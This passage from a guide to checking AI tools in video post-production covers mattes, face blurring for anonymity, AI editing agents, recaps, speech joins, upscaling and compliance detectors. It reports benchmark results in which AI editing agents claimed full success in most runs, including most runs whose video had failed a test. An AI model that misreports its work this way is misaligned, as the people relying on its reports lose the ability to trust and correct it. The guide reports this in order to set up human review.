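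Software can do some of the checking. Yang and colleagues built an evaluator that marks each pixel of a matte as reliable or erroneous without a correct matte for comparison. They made it to improve training, but a similar tool could point artists to suspicious edges. However, it evaluates one frame at a time, so it can't detect flicker. It also relies on the segmentation outline to identify the subject, so it would probably pass a well-cut matte of the wrong person.

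### Removing wires and objects

Removing an object from a shot also begins with a matte, this time of the object itself. To remove a stunt wire, for example, the artist marks the wire, the software tracks it, and a second process fills the gap. If the camera or the actor moves, a nearby frame may show the background behind the wire, which the software can copy. Otherwise, the software has to generate the missing background.

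Wires are hard to mask because they are so thin. Lim and colleagues list wires and hair among the details that a binary mask tends to lose, so the mask should be wider than the wire. Larger objects leave shadows and reflections, which need removing too. *EffectErase* (2026) describes a research system that removes objects from video. The researchers checked the first mask of each clip by hand and used SAM 2 to extend it through the later frames, then reviewed every sequence and discarded those in which the mask failed to cover the object throughout. An effects team can't discard difficult shots, because the director wants those too.

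The checking routine for mattes works here with small changes. At normal speed, the artist should look for a patch that slides against the wall behind it or looks softer than its surroundings. The artist should then step through the frames where the wire crosses the actor or a detailed background, since a few centimetres of it often survive there. After every new attempt, the artist should also flick between the original and the cleaned version to see whether anything else changed. Eyeline's Kevin Baillie told Hogg that artists working on final shots end up fighting generative tools to get output that is specific enough.

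When software removes an object from a shot, it fills the gap with generated detail, which rarely matters in a drama but may matter in a factual programme. Suppose an editor removes a lamp stand from footage of a house after a shooting, and the software fills the space with unbroken plaster. If there was a bullet hole behind the stand, the programme now shows an undamaged wall. Similarly, removing a bystander from footage of a protest makes the crowd look smaller. A producer who knows the original footage should approve each removal, after first considering whether the programme could crop the shot or leave the object in.

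### Why hiding a person needs every frame

A ten-minute interview with a witness at 25 frames a second contains 15,000 frames. Software that covers the witness's face in 99.9 per cent of them leaves it exposed in 15. Those 15 frames last 0.6 seconds in total, and someone watching at normal speed might not notice them, but someone looking for the witness can pause on any of them.

If failures occurred at random, the software could fail on no more than about 3.4 frames in a million to have a 95 per cent chance of getting through the interview without one. In practice, failures come in runs, for example when a hand passes in front of the face. This makes an interview without failures more likely, but not by enough. If each run lasted 15 frames, software that succeeded on 99.9 per cent of frames would average one run per interview and have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one.

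Some techniques that improve a matte make a blur less safe. SAM 3 suppresses an outline when too few recent detections support it, and Image Engine's pipeline drops doubtful masks. A compositor would see the gap and fill it, but when the mask is meant to hide a face, dropping it exposes the face. A blur should therefore be larger than the face, and when the tracker loses its target, the blur should stay where it was or expand to cover the whole frame. If the person sits still, an editor can place one large fixed block in minutes without relying on a tracker.

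A correctly applied blur can also be lost later in production. *McEvoy and Television New Zealand Ltd* (2025), a decision by New Zealand's Broadcasting Standards Authority (BSA), describes such a case. The broadcaster TVNZ had interviewed a former member of Destiny Church, a victim of domestic abuse who was living in hiding and took part on condition that her face stayed hidden. Its news team filmed her in shadow and blurred the picture as an extra precaution. The footage then became corrupted as it moved between systems. Someone re-cut the story from the original shots, and because of a miscommunication nobody blurred them again.

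Several members of the team watched the new version before broadcast and saw only a face in shadow, but her features were visible on some viewers' televisions, depending on brightness, colour settings and viewing angle. TVNZ learned of the problem at 9.15 that evening, about three hours after the bulletin, and removed the story before putting the programme online. The woman later said nobody in her new community had recognised her. The BSA still upheld the complaint, called the error serious and ordered TVNZ to pay NZ$500 in costs.

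AI played no part in the mistake, but a re-edit could remove an AI blur just as easily. Several people had looked at the item, but none seems to have checked that the blur was there. TVNZ now films anonymous interviewees from behind or completely obscures their features. It attaches restriction notes to the footage and flattens the finished video so that nobody can alter the effect.

### What identifies someone besides the face

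Reflections are easy to forget. When an editor clicks on a face, the software tracks that face, but its reflection in a window or glossy table is a separate object that needs its own mask. Prompting SAM 3 to find every "face" might catch both, but in its developers' image tests of this kind of request, it reached only 74 per cent of estimated human performance.

A person whose face is blurred can still be recognised by their voice. In 2013 Ofcom ruled on a BBC *Panorama* programme about gambling that had obscured the face of an addict, "Mr C", but left his voice unaltered. His friends recognised him, according to Press Gazette's *Panorama breached privacy by identifying ‘anonymous’ gambling addict source*. Mr C had seen an early edit and raised concerns, as iMediaEthics' *BBC's Interview with Anonymous Source Wasn't so Anonymous* recounts. The BBC responded by adding blurring, changing the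 lighting and removing an image. It believed he had then approved the use of his own voice, which he disputed. Ofcom upheld his complaint and the BBC cancelled all future showings, according to IAPP (2013), an association of privacy professionals.

A person whose face is blurred can still be identified from the rest of the picture. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) investigated a Channel Seven Adelaide news report that blurred a child's face but named the location and zoomed in on the child under a spotlight. According to ACMA's *7 News breaches privacy and distressing content requirements* (2026), this revealed the child's physique, mannerisms and school uniform, which could have been enough for people at the school or in the neighbourhood to identify the child. A face blur that worked in every frame would not have changed this. ACMA's *Investigation report no. BI-755*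 (2026) records breaches of two privacy clauses and of a rule on distressing material.

Simkins' *Ofcom upholds complaints of privacy infringement in relation to Channel 5 documentary* (2018), a law firm's note on another Ofcom ruling, warns broadcasters that people who know someone may recognise them despite a blurred face. How thorough the disguise must be depends on what the contributor was promised. The woman in the TVNZ interview accepted that church members would know her, partly by her voice, but wanted to stay unrecognised where she now lived. Mr C's friends, however, should not have been able to recognise him. The production needs to write down who must not recognise the contributor before anyone can judge whether the disguise works.

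Software may also be able to recognise a blurred face. A blur replaces each pixel with an average of those around it, so a light blur leaves the broad pattern of the face in place. Someone with photographs of five suspects can blur them in the same way and see which best matches the footage. A long interview makes this easier because it provides thousands of slightly different frames to compare. A solid block of colour contains nothing to match, so it is safer for anyone in real danger.

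Replacing a face with an artificial one, instead of blurring it, lets viewers see an expression. IBC reports that the BBC says it will label AI face-swapping when it uses it to anonymise contributors. Replacements are harder to check than blurs. A failed blur leaves a sharp face where there should be a smudge, but a failed replacement may show the real face for only a frame or two, and at normal speed the change can look like a flicker of light.

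The new face also affects what viewers understand. If the software turns a grimace into something like a smile, the witness seems to take the subject lightly. The checker needs to see the original footage alongside the disguised version to catch this. The checker should also make sure the invented face doesn't resemble a real person connected with the story. The contributor's gestures and way of speaking usually remain after the swap.

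### Checking a disguise

The checker should use the exported file that will go to air, since a blur in the editing project may be missing from the export. They should watch it once with the sound off, looking away from the face, to find uniforms, tattoos, street signs and reflections. They should then listen with the picture off to check the voice and catch any names the contributor lets slip. Finally, they should turn up the screen brightness and step through every frame in which the contributor appears. At two frames a second, the ten-minute interview takes just over two hours, or about £83 at the £40 an hour used earlier, which is trivial compared with the harm to an exposed witness. A second person should repeat the check on a different kind of screen, because TVNZ's staff all missed a face that some viewers at home could see.

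These are sensible levels of checking for the tasks in this section:

| Task | Level of checking | Sign-off for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Matte for a temporary composite | Sampling | None |
| Matte for a final shot | Full review, or sampling for plain backgrounds once the post house has measured a low error rate there | Effects supervisor, as part of approving the shot |
| Wire or object removal in a drama | Full review | Effects supervisor, as part of approving the shot |
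| Wire or object removal in a factual programme | Full review against the original footage | Producer who knows the original footage |
| Blur or block hiding a person, including a passer-by | Full review of every frame and the sound | Named person with editorial authority |
| AI replacement face or voice hiding a person | The same, with the original footage alongside | Named person with editorial authority |

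Blurs that cover nudity or a brand for a particular market use the same tracking, but the level of checking depends on that market's rules. A temporary matte should get the same checks as a final shot as soon as somebody decides to keep it. An ordinary blur should also be checked more strictly if the production learns that the person behind it is in danger, even if the programme has already passed its checks.

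## Editing: rough cuts, highlights, recaps and restoration

Faults in a matte or a blur are usually visible in the picture, but an edit can mislead viewers even when every frame is genuine and technically sound, because of what the software left out or which clips it joined.

### How the software builds an edit

AI editing usually begins by turning the footage into text. Speech recognition produces a transcript with start and end times for every word, and a vision model describes the picture. *Prompt-Driven Agentic Video Editing System* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes software that condenses feature films into narrated recaps. The software keeps one frame per second and processes the film in overlapping fifteen-minute segments to build a summary of the plot and characters. It then goes through the film again in five-minute scenes, takes notes about every 20 seconds, and compares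 them with the summary to correct names and contradictions.

Without that comparison, the score for detail fell from 4.46 out of 5 to 2.39 when people marked a model's answers, based on the notes, to questions about eight films. At one frame per second, even good notes may miss a glance that lasts half a second.

The software then selects passages. Many systems use a language model to read the notes and pick whatever fits the user's request. Others score shots by patterns a model has learned from existing films. FilmGPT, the model in *Autoregressive Modeling of Film with Applications in Video Montage* (2026), uses the picture and sound to select, trim and pace shots, without reasoning in words. It can also work with a language model that proposes shots to suit the request, which FilmGPT then makes into a sequence.

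The selection becomes a timeline, which sets the order of the clips and where each one starts and ends. Even when every clip suits the subject, the cuts between them can be abrupt. *Clips2Story* (2026) smooths these cuts by having a language model write short linking narration, which adds statements that nobody made in the footage. The system then finds footage of the right length to run under each line.

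Trimming comes last. Ding and colleagues' software uses the transcript to move each cut so that it doesn't clip a word. It also shifts cuts to the beat of the music, unless that would interrupt the narration. Trimming can't fix earlier mistakes, so if the notes give a line to the wrong character, the clip will still show the wrong person.

### What professional editors found

*Timeline-Bench* (Gupta, Arora and Tankala, 2026) gave 16 AI agents 56 real editing assignments, including film scenes, interviews and commercials. Each agent received a written brief and the raw material, and had up to five hours to deliver a finished video. An assignment counted as complete if the video met the delivery specification, followed the brief's explicit requirements and passed a quality test, in which three AI judges compared it with a professional's edit of the same material. The researchers calibrated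 this test on the opinions of 43 video editors, who watched the two versions without knowing which was which.

The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with about 1,900 words of editing advice, completed 15 of the 56 assignments, or 26.8 per cent. The average was 14 per cent. The human editors preferred the professional version in 83.5 per cent of their judgments and the agent's in 11.1 per cent, and had no meaningful preference in the rest.

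Most of the failures were hard to identify. Of the notes explaining a preference for the professional version, 95 per cent mentioned something good about it, but only 44 per cent named a problem in the agent's version. The agents cut too slowly, changing shots 0.72 times as often as the professionals and holding their longest static shot 1.5 times as long. The clearest errors were sound defects and repeated footage. One agent, which operated DaVinci Resolve using the screen and mouse and could not process sound, missed 41.5 per cent of the spoken lines that the briefs required. In 18.5 per cent of the judgments against it, editors noticed leftover clapperboards, crew talk or retakes, including an audible "Action!"

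The agents mostly saw the footage as still images and read the speech as a transcript, which probably explains the weak pacing. Nearly all of them checked their own videos for defects before finishing, but only 5.5 per cent of the problems they reported after a check concerned pacing, story or choice of shots, compared with 66 per cent of the editors' notes. The agents claimed full success in their final messages in 93 per cent of all runs and in 95.5 per cent of those where the video failed a test. A post house should therefore give no weight to an agent's report that the edit is finished and correct.

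The quality test was demanding because an agent's video had to score higher than the professional edit to pass. The editors disagreed so often about individual pairs that the results are much better evidence about agents in general than about any single video. No assignment required more than about five minutes of finished video, so the study can't show how an agent would handle an hour-long drama.

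### Syncing, logging and silence removal

Film crews usually record sound on a separate machine, and software matches it to the picture by timecode or by comparing it with the camera's own rough recording. A wrong match puts the words out of sync with the lips. Drift, where a clip starts in sync and slowly slips, is more awkward, so an assistant editor should check the end of a long take as well as the beginning. Wide shots and shots of people's backs need extra care because nobody can see the lips. Otherwise, checking a sample of clips is enough, since the editor will notice most errors while working.

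Logging, or labelling the clips, also needs only sampling and a clip count, and neither job needs a sign-off. The assistant should compare the number of clips in each scene with the number on the camera crew's report, because a difference often means that a take has gone into the wrong scene.

Silence removal is riskier, especially when the software also removes "um", false starts and rambling. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *RoughCut-Bench*, tested eight models on 84 transcripts of people talking to camera, in which professionals had marked what should go. These are the results for four of them:

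| Model | Fillers found | Words wrongly cut for each filler removed | False starts handled correctly | Marked digressions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91% | 1.5 | 34% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 90% | 1.4 | 50% | 61% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 66% | 0.6 | 49% | 45% |
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 65% | 0.4 | 45% | 10% |

The average transcript had 438 words and 11 fillers. At these rates, GPT-5.5 would remove ten of the fillers, along with about 15 words that should have stayed. Seed-2.0-Lite cuts less and leaves much more of the tidying to the editor. Newer models may well do better, but there will still be a trade-off between cutting too much and too little.

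False starts are the most dangerous of these. If a presenter says "we open on Tuesday, sorry, Thursday", the software has to remove "Tuesday" and keep "Thursday". If it removes "Thursday" instead, the sentence still sounds fluent but gives the wrong day. The best of the eight models handled only 54 per cent of such cases correctly.

Other faults are easier to hear, such as a clipped breath or a sudden change in the background hum. With a presenter's own script, an editor can compare the software's list of deletions with the transcript in a few minutes and then listen to the doubtful joins. This is a flagged review and needs no separate sign-off, but an interview needs full review.

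### Reframing for phones

A widescreen picture has an aspect ratio of 16:9 and an upright phone screen 9:16, so a crop that keeps the full height keeps only about 32 per cent of the picture. Ding and colleagues' software estimates people's poses to select whom the crop should follow. The crop may follow the person speaking and leave out the person they are threatening, or cut a caption in half. When two people talk at once, the frame may swing back and forth between them.

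Simple facts about a shot are enough to flag most of these cases. An editor should look at every shot that contains two or more people, on-screen text or an important object near the edge, and can leave shots of a single presenter against a plain wall to the software. No separate sign-off is needed.

This changes if the software fills the new shape by generating extra picture instead of cropping. In January 2024, Australia's Nine News showed an altered picture of the Victorian politician Georgie Purcell in a story about duck hunting. She had been wearing a dress, but the picture showed her in a top that exposed her midriff, according to Thomson (2024), in *Nine was slammed for ‘AI editing’ a Victorian MP’s dress*. Purcell accused the channel of sexism.

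Nine apologised. Its news director, Hugh Nailon, said the graphics department had resized an image from the internet and "the automation by Photoshop" had produced an image that didn't match the original. Adobe, which makes Photoshop, said any changes to the image "would have required human intervention and approval", according to The New Daily's *Adobe casts doubt on Nine's photo-editing excuse* (2024).

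Both statements could be partly true, since the software might have invented the clothing and a person might have accepted the result. But clicking to accept a generated image is a poor substitute for comparing it with the photograph before approving it. Any generated extension of a real person's picture needs full review against the original and a sign-off. Adding a plain border at the top and bottom instead of extending the picture avoids the problem.

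### Sports highlights

Software can look for highlights using crowd noise, the commentator's voice, the picture or a change in the score. Zhao and colleagues also tested how well models choose highlights, using 101 sets of short clips that included some sport. Gemini 3.0 Pro, which had the best overall score on the general cases, found 57 per cent of the moments professionals had chosen, and 49 per cent of its own choices matched theirs. When the user added instructions such as a target length, both figures fell to about 34 per cent. These figures are only a loose guide to a football match, because the sets averaged about three minutes of footage and a second professional might reasonably have chosen different moments.

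Many competitions also have people who record goals, cards and substitutions as they happen, which gives the software more reliable information. If a recorded goal triggers the clip, the software only has to set where the clip starts and ends. The clip may still start too late and miss the pass, or leave out the referee's later decision to disallow the goal. Comparing the clips with the official list of events will reveal a missing goal or one that didn't count.

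Some clips could be unfair to a player by starting too late. If a defender elbows an opponent, who pushes him ten seconds later, a clip that starts at the push makes the opponent look like the aggressor. Clips of red cards, fights, serious injuries and trouble in the crowd need a sign-off and full review by an editor who has seen the preceding minute. Routine goals and saves need only flagged review. The official match record is a better basis for the flags than the editing software's confidence score, because the software can misclassify an incident and still give it a high score.

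### Rough cuts of scripted scenes

Software can produce a usable first assembly when it has a script to follow. In Gupta and colleagues' test, the agents did best on student and practice films, which made up much of the scripted drama. Editors preferred the agent's version of these films, or had no preference, in 28.7 per cent of judgments, compared with 6.8 per cent for short social-media videos. The agents' main strength was story, and one editor noted that an agent got into a heist story more directly than the professional had.

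Systems that edit by matching dialogue to a screenplay handle poorly what the script leaves out. They can find the take in which the actor says every word correctly, but the better performance may be the one with a dropped word. They have even less information for choosing reaction shots, because the person listening says nothing. A cut with this problem shows whoever is speaking, line after line, and seems flat even though the story makes sense.

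The editor should watch the day's footage before opening the AI's cut. Otherwise the editor starts from the software's choices and may never consider a strong take that it left out. After that, the editor's usual revisions serve as the full review, and picture lock as the sign-off.

### Recaps

A series recap condenses several hours into a few minutes, usually with narration of the plot. In November 2025 Amazon's Prime Video began testing AI video recaps on series including *Fallout*, *The Rig*, *Bosch* and *Upload*, according to *Prime Video Pulls AI Show Recaps After Fans Spot Fallout Errors* (Alston, 2025). The software chose clips, summarised the plot and added an AI voice.

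Viewers of the *Fallout* recap soon noticed that the narrator placed the flashbacks in the 1950s, though they take place in 2077. The series gives its future a 1950s look, so software that relied on the pictures could easily have made this mistake. Thurrott reports that the recap also misstated the end of the season, saying that one main character, Cooper Howard, gives another, Lucy, the choice to "die or join him". Prime Video took the recap down on 12 December, five days before the second season began.

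Tangermann reports in *Amazon Deletes AI-Generated Recap of “Fallout” Season 1* that one viewer complained that a single person watching the recap from start to finish would have caught the errors. That is probably true of someone who knew the series. To anyone else, the "1950s" date given confidently in the voiceover would have seemed to fit the old-fashioned clothes on screen.

Ratings from ordinary viewers can also miss this kind of error. Ding and colleagues showed eight regular viewers of recaps four videos made by their software and eight made by people. The software's videos scored 2.75 out of 5 for professional editing and the human-made ones scored 4.38, but the watchability scores were closer, at 3.94 and 4.28. Watchability included whether the recap explained the plot coherently, which a recap can do even when it gets the plot wrong.

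Someone who has seen the whole season therefore needs to review the full recap, and the person responsible for the series then needs to sign it off. The reviewer should print the narration, write beside each statement the episode and time that support it, and delete any statement that no scene supports. The reviewer also needs to check that the footage shows the event being narrated, because software that looks for matching footage may choose a similar scene from another episode. This might take an hour or two for a few minutes of video, still much less than making the recap by hand.

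### Interviews and speeches

The BBC's *Panorama* documentary *Trump: A Second Chance?*, broadcast on 28 October 2024, shows how joining two genuine clips can create a false impression. People made this edit, and none of the reports attributes it to AI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the programme joined three quotes from two parts of Donald Trump's speech of 6 January 2021, delivered almost an hour apart. They sounded like one passage in which he urged supporters to march with him and "fight like hell". It left out a part in which he said he wanted them to demonstrate peacefully.

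In November 2025 the BBC apologised to President Trump for a documentary edit, admitting that it "unintentionally created the impression" of "a single continuous section of the speech" (Axios, *BBC formally apologizes to President Trump for documentary edit*, 2025). The BBC also accepted that the edit gave the mistaken impression of a direct call for violent action. Two of its most senior leaders had resigned a few days earlier.

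Trump sued for $10 billion. On 10 November 2026 Judge Jeffrey Kuntz allowed the defamation claim to continue but left open whether Trump could prove it, according to CBS News' *Federal judge denies motion to dismiss Trump's defamation case against the BBC*. The BBC's reply of 1 December argued that the implications of the clip "are true or substantially true", according to Raw Story's *BBC reverses course against Trump with bold claim in huge court battle* (2026). An appeals court has since refused to halt the case, and the court in Florida has not set a trial date, according to Fakti's *Court Rejects BBC’s Attempt to Stop Trump Lawsuit*. The claim is undecided, but the BBC had already conceded that the edit misled viewers.

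No technical check, whether for loudness, black frames or faked speech, would have flagged this edit, because Trump said every word and the pictures were real.

AI software could easily make the same kind of join. If a producer asks for the moments when a speaker stirs up the crowd, the software will look for those moments, and a call for calm doesn't match the request. Tools that cut unneeded material add to the risk. The professionals who prepared Zhao and colleagues' test marked off-topic explanations and digressions for removal, which makes sense for a fashion tutorial. But in a political interview, a sentence that sounds like a digression may be the qualification that makes the answer fair.

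Software can at least help the checker find the joins, since the timeline already contains the times of every clip. The check goes as follows:

1. List every join between two pieces of the same person's speech, with the length of the material between them. The *Panorama* join would have stood out with a gap of nearly 55 minutes.
2. Read the transcript of whatever the edit removed at each join, however short. A missing "not" lasts a fraction of a second. Look for conditions, denials and changes of subject.
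3. Compare each answer with the question that the person was actually answering.
4. Play the finished passage to somebody who hasn't seen the footage and ask what the speaker meant. Then compare their answer with the full transcript.
5. If the passages come from different parts of a speech, tell viewers so, for example with a line of narration. A shot of the crowd over the join does the opposite, because it hides the gap.

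This is full review, and it needs sign-off from a named person with editorial authority who has read the omitted passages. The same requirement applies to a thirty-second trailer for the programme, where the pressure to shorten a quote is greatest.

### Does factual editing always need a human decision?

The *Panorama* case is a strong argument that it does. Deciding whether a join is fair means understanding what the speaker meant and what viewers will take from it, and a wrong decision can do enormous harm. People made the wrong decision in that case, so a human decision clearly isn't sufficient, but at least someone could have read the rest of the speech and objected.

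Routine sports clips are the best case against always requiring human final control. One unbroken clip can show a goal, the official record confirms what happened, and the company can replace a bad clip within minutes. Speed also matters, because viewers value the clip most just after the goal.

In an invented example, a league produces 400 routine clips in a weekend, and an editor paid £40 an hour needs a minute to check each one. That costs 67 pence per clip, or about £267 in total. If 2 per cent of the clips have a fault, the editor catches 80 per cent of them, and a typical fault costs £20 in complaints and repairs, each check is worth only 32 pence. For a clip of a red card, where an unfair edit might cost £2,000, a check is worth £32 at the same fault and detection rates. Checking the red card clip would still be worth much more than checking a routine one even if these figures changed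 quite a lot.

Choosing where a clip starts is also an editorial decision, as the elbow and the push show, and that is a good reason to hold back disputed incidents. For an ordinary goal, a person has already made the decision by writing the rule, such as starting the clip 15 seconds before the goal and ending it 20 seconds after. A named editor can approve that rule, check a sample of clips every weekend and withdraw the rule if faults increase.

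Automatic release is reasonable for unbroken clips of events that an independent record confirms, once the rule has held back anything that could be unfair to someone. It isn't reasonable for edited speech, even in sport. Removing "if the referee was right" from a manager's post-match answer could turn a cautious remark into an accusation, so the interview needs the same care as a politician's.

### Restoration of old programmes

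Restoration software removes scratches and noise, steadies the picture and enlarges it for modern screens. Going from 480 lines to 1,080 multiplies the number of pixels by about five. Ordinary enlargement calculates the extra pixels from their neighbours, so the result looks soft. An AI upscaler produces a sharper picture by adding detail that resembles the pictures it was trained on, but some of that detail was never in the recording.

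In early 2025, viewers noticed strange images in Netflix's version of *A Different World*, an American sitcom that began in the 1980s. PetaPixel's *Netflix Used AI Tech to Upscale 1980s Sitcom With Nightmarish Results* (2025) describes distorted hands, misaligned faces and spoiled logos in the opening credits, and unnatural faces in the episodes. One viewer, Todd Vaziri, also pointed out that many shots flickered. According to Futurism, background writing that was too blurred to read in the original became a garbled script.

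Netflix had not disclosed how it enlarged the programme, so the use of AI is an inference from the faults. It is a strong inference, because ordinary enlargement would have left the writing blurred rather than turning it into new symbols.

These faults are easy to find if someone looks in the right places:

- **Writing:** signs, posters, book covers and credits. Letters that were unreadable in the source should still be unreadable.
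- **Small faces and hands:** people at the back of a room, where the source has only a few pixels for each face.
- **Movement:** textures such as hair and patterned clothing, which may shimmer at normal speed.
- **Changes of shot:** an actor whose face looks slightly different in close-up and in the wide shot.

The checker should compare the restored version with the source. Watching a half-hour episode once costs about £20 at the rate used above, and the opening credits deserve a slower check because a fault there repeats in every episode. For a comedy or drama, it makes sense for a restoration supervisor to review the full restoration and sign it off as part of approving the new master. If the upscaler spoils a shot, the supervisor can use ordinary enlargement instead and accept a softer picture. The company should keep the unrestored recording, because a better tool may come along and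 would need to work from the original picture, without detail that an earlier tool invented.

News and documentary footage needs stricter limits. An upscaler could turn a blurred number plate into a readable one that belongs to somebody else, or give a face in a crowd the features of a person who wasn't there. As with object removal, a producer who knows the original footage should check every restored shot against it and sign off the result. Ordinary enlargement is better for faces, writing and anything else that might identify a person or establish a fact, even if the shot looks worse.

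## Censorship: finding what must be cut, bleeped or blurred

A compliance editor who prepares a late-night drama for an early-evening slot has to find everything the new slot doesn't allow, then decide what to do about each item. Software can do much of the finding. The deciding is harder to automate, because a word that is acceptable at one hour, or from one speaker, may be unacceptable at another. The work has six steps:

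1. Choose the rules for the market, channel and time slot.
2. Run speech and image detectors on the programme.
3. Review what they flag.
4. Choose a treatment for each item, such as a mute, a bleep, a blur or a cut, or an age label for the whole programme.
5. Watch the result in context.
6. Have a named person approve that version.

### Choosing the rules

British television broadcasters should not generally show material unsuitable for children between 5.30am and the 9pm watershed, according to Ofcom's *Public attitudes towards offensive language on television, radio and video-on-demand* (2026), which reports research by the polling company Ipsos.

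Ipsos surveyed 4,289 UK adults online in March 2026 about 183 potentially offensive words and phrases. According to Ofcom's account of the method, at least 1,000 people rated each one, separately for television before and after the watershed. Ipsos also ran 24 focus groups and 10 long interviews. Participants felt society had become more tolerant of swearing and less tolerant of discriminatory language, which they considered more harmful. Terms about race, nationality and ethnicity were among the least acceptable, and people thought some of them harmful at any hour.

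In Ofcom's *Context and intent shape audience views on offensive language*, participants seldom judged a word on its own. The speaker's motive was one of the strongest influences. The speaker's identity and the type of programme also mattered, as did any warning, apology or bleep. People held the BBC to particularly high standards and expected some other channels to push boundaries. They accepted more from on-demand services, where they felt they had chosen the programme themselves. Ofcom now rates each term separately for before and after the watershed, so a detector's word list for British television needs at least two ratings per word.

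The findings about motive and speaker come mainly from discussions, which are better for explaining people's reasoning than for measuring it. The Broadcasting Standards Authority's *Language that may offend in broadcasting (2025)* has figures for New Zealand, where 1,501 adults judged 31 words in 12 settings. The table gives the percentage who found each of four words totally or fairly unacceptable.

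| Setting | F-word | "Bitch" | "Mental" | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast radio host | 74 | 67 | 46 | 89 |
| News presenter | 72 | 65 | 41 | 88 |
| Person interviewed for a factual programme | 60 | 54 | 33 | 85 |
| TV drama or comedy, 7pm to 8.30pm | 58 | 48 | 34 | 84 |
| TV drama after 8.30pm | 46 | 38 | 28 | 78 |
| Stand-up comedy after 8.30pm | 44 | 38 | 29 | 78 |

The setting changes the figure by 30 percentage points for the F-word but by only 11 for the N-word. A later slot might therefore be enough for a drama full of ordinary swearing, but it would help little with one that contains racial slurs.

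The rules also need to come from the country where the content will be shown. In New Zealand, 15 of the 26 words surveyed in both 2021 and 2025 had become less acceptable, including some general swear words, while British participants described growing tolerance of swearing.

Context sometimes makes no difference to the outcome. In September 2025 a guest on Talk, a British radio and television station, quoted a social-media post containing the C-word at 11.44am. Ofcom accepted that the quotation was relevant to the discussion but still found a breach, according to RadioToday's *Talk in breach after radio guest drops a C-bomb before lunch*. For the strongest words before the watershed, a word list is a fairly good guide to what must be removed, if the detector recognises every use.

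A distributor that sells to many countries doesn't have to repeat the search for each one. The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), which gives films and videos their UK age ratings, has piloted a system called CLEARD. The BBFC says it generates ratings for several countries from the notes of one expert viewing. This works only if the notes cover everything any of those countries restricts. British participants generally accepted common religious expressions used as exclamations, so a viewer in London might not log one that another country would bleep.

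### How detectors work

A speech detector compares a timed transcript of the soundtrack with a list of words. Some systems also give the surrounding sentences to a language model. Shouting, music and mumbling make words harder to recognise. The racial slur the BBC left in its BAFTA broadcast was "extremely indistinct", as Paul reports in *BBC broke editorial standards by airing BAFTAs racial slur, review finds*.

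An image detector scores frames for content such as nudity, blood and weapons. To save money, some systems examine only one frame per second, which gives them a 40 per cent chance of catching nudity that lasts 0.4 seconds. Examining only one frame per shot can be worse, because in a long shot such content may appear after that frame.

The operator then sets a threshold score, and the detector flags anything that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more of the relevant material but usually produces more false flags too.

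Some tools only flag content and leave the decision to a person. The BBFC's Mira, for example, records the strength, severity and timing of each issue. The BBFC claims that Mira reduces human error and spots details people could miss, but it developed the tool itself.

Other tools also apply the change, muting each word or blurring each body they find. A miss reaches the audience with either kind of tool. A false flag wastes only a few seconds of a reviewer's time if the tool just flags, but if the tool applies the change, a harmless line disappears, and a reviewer who doesn't know the original may not realise that anything is missing. If a company wants automatic changes, it should have the tool make them on a copy and list each one beside the original, so that a person can accept or reject it.

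### Where context defeats the detector

Word lists make some simple mistakes, such as flagging "bitch" in a programme about dog breeding. The operator can fix many of these with exceptions. Other cases depend on knowledge that isn't in the word or the image.

Suppose a morning health programme demonstrates how to check a breast for lumps. A nudity detector may score this as highly as a topless scene in a nightclub, but blurring it would defeat the purpose. Later the same channel shows a drama in which a couple have sex under a sheet. The detector gives this scene a low score because no bare skin appears, although it is much less suitable for the morning. In a country that forbids all nudity on television, the compliance editor might have to blur the health item anyway.

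Violence often happens off screen. If a father takes off his belt and shuts a door, and the audience then hears a child crying, an image detector can score only the closed door. A detector may also flag harmless images, such as people covered in red paint at a paintball match. The Guardian's *The Pitt and Game of Thrones spinoff given age ratings* (2026) reports that a BBFC tool misidentified red paint, presumably as blood.

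Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, are harder still. Washington Newsday's *According to an Ofcom survey, discrimination is more offensive than swear words* quotes Ofcom's 2021 research on the word "queer". Participants usually considered it inappropriate as an insult unless there was a strong reason, such as a drama exposing homophobia. They also recognised it as an inoffensive description of identity and cited programmes such as *Queer Eye*. A tool that treated every use the same way would either silence a gay presenter describing himself or let the insult through.

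A language model that reads the whole scene can do better than a word list, but it may need to know who is speaking, and it can't tell from a voice whether someone is gay. Even when people know who is speaking, they disagree. In the 2026 research, some participants found reclaimed words empowering, while others thought they made offensive terms seem normal. No list can settle such cases, so a compliance editor should pass them to someone with editorial authority.

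### How accurate the detectors are

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi et al., 2025) compared six AI models with professional moderators on 1,500 social-media videos. The researchers work for Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable videos. The videos covered drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content, which some advertisers must avoid. The models and moderators judged at most the first 60 seconds of each video. The models answered yes-or-no questions for each category, such as whether a video featured alcohol, and a single "yes" put the video in that category.

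These are the results for the moderators and five of the models. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one score, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both are high. The cost is for all 1,500 videos.

| Who judged | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall for death, injury and conflict | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human moderators | 98% | 97% | 0.98 | 96% | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 98% | 0.91 | 95% | $56 |
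| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 87% | 95% | 0.91 | 91% | $28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92% | 85% | 0.88 | 72% | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 83% | 0.87 | 64% | $419 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 87% | 86% | 0.86 | 76% | $459 |

The moderators were the most accurate overall and cost about 65 cents a video, compared with about 2 cents for Flash-Lite. Gemini 2.0 Flash found slightly more of the relevant videos than the moderators did, but it also wrongly flagged many more. GPT-4o missed more than a third of the videos about death, injury and conflict. In that category, adding the video to the text raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 0.79 to 0.91, compared with a rise from 0.90 to 0.91 for drugs, alcohol and tobacco.

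The mistakes resembled those produced by a word list. Every model classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug-related, and two also misclassified a lawn-care company's video titled "grass dealer" that way. The models were generally worse in languages other than English. But all of them correctly marked a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, as violent, which a moderator had failed to do.

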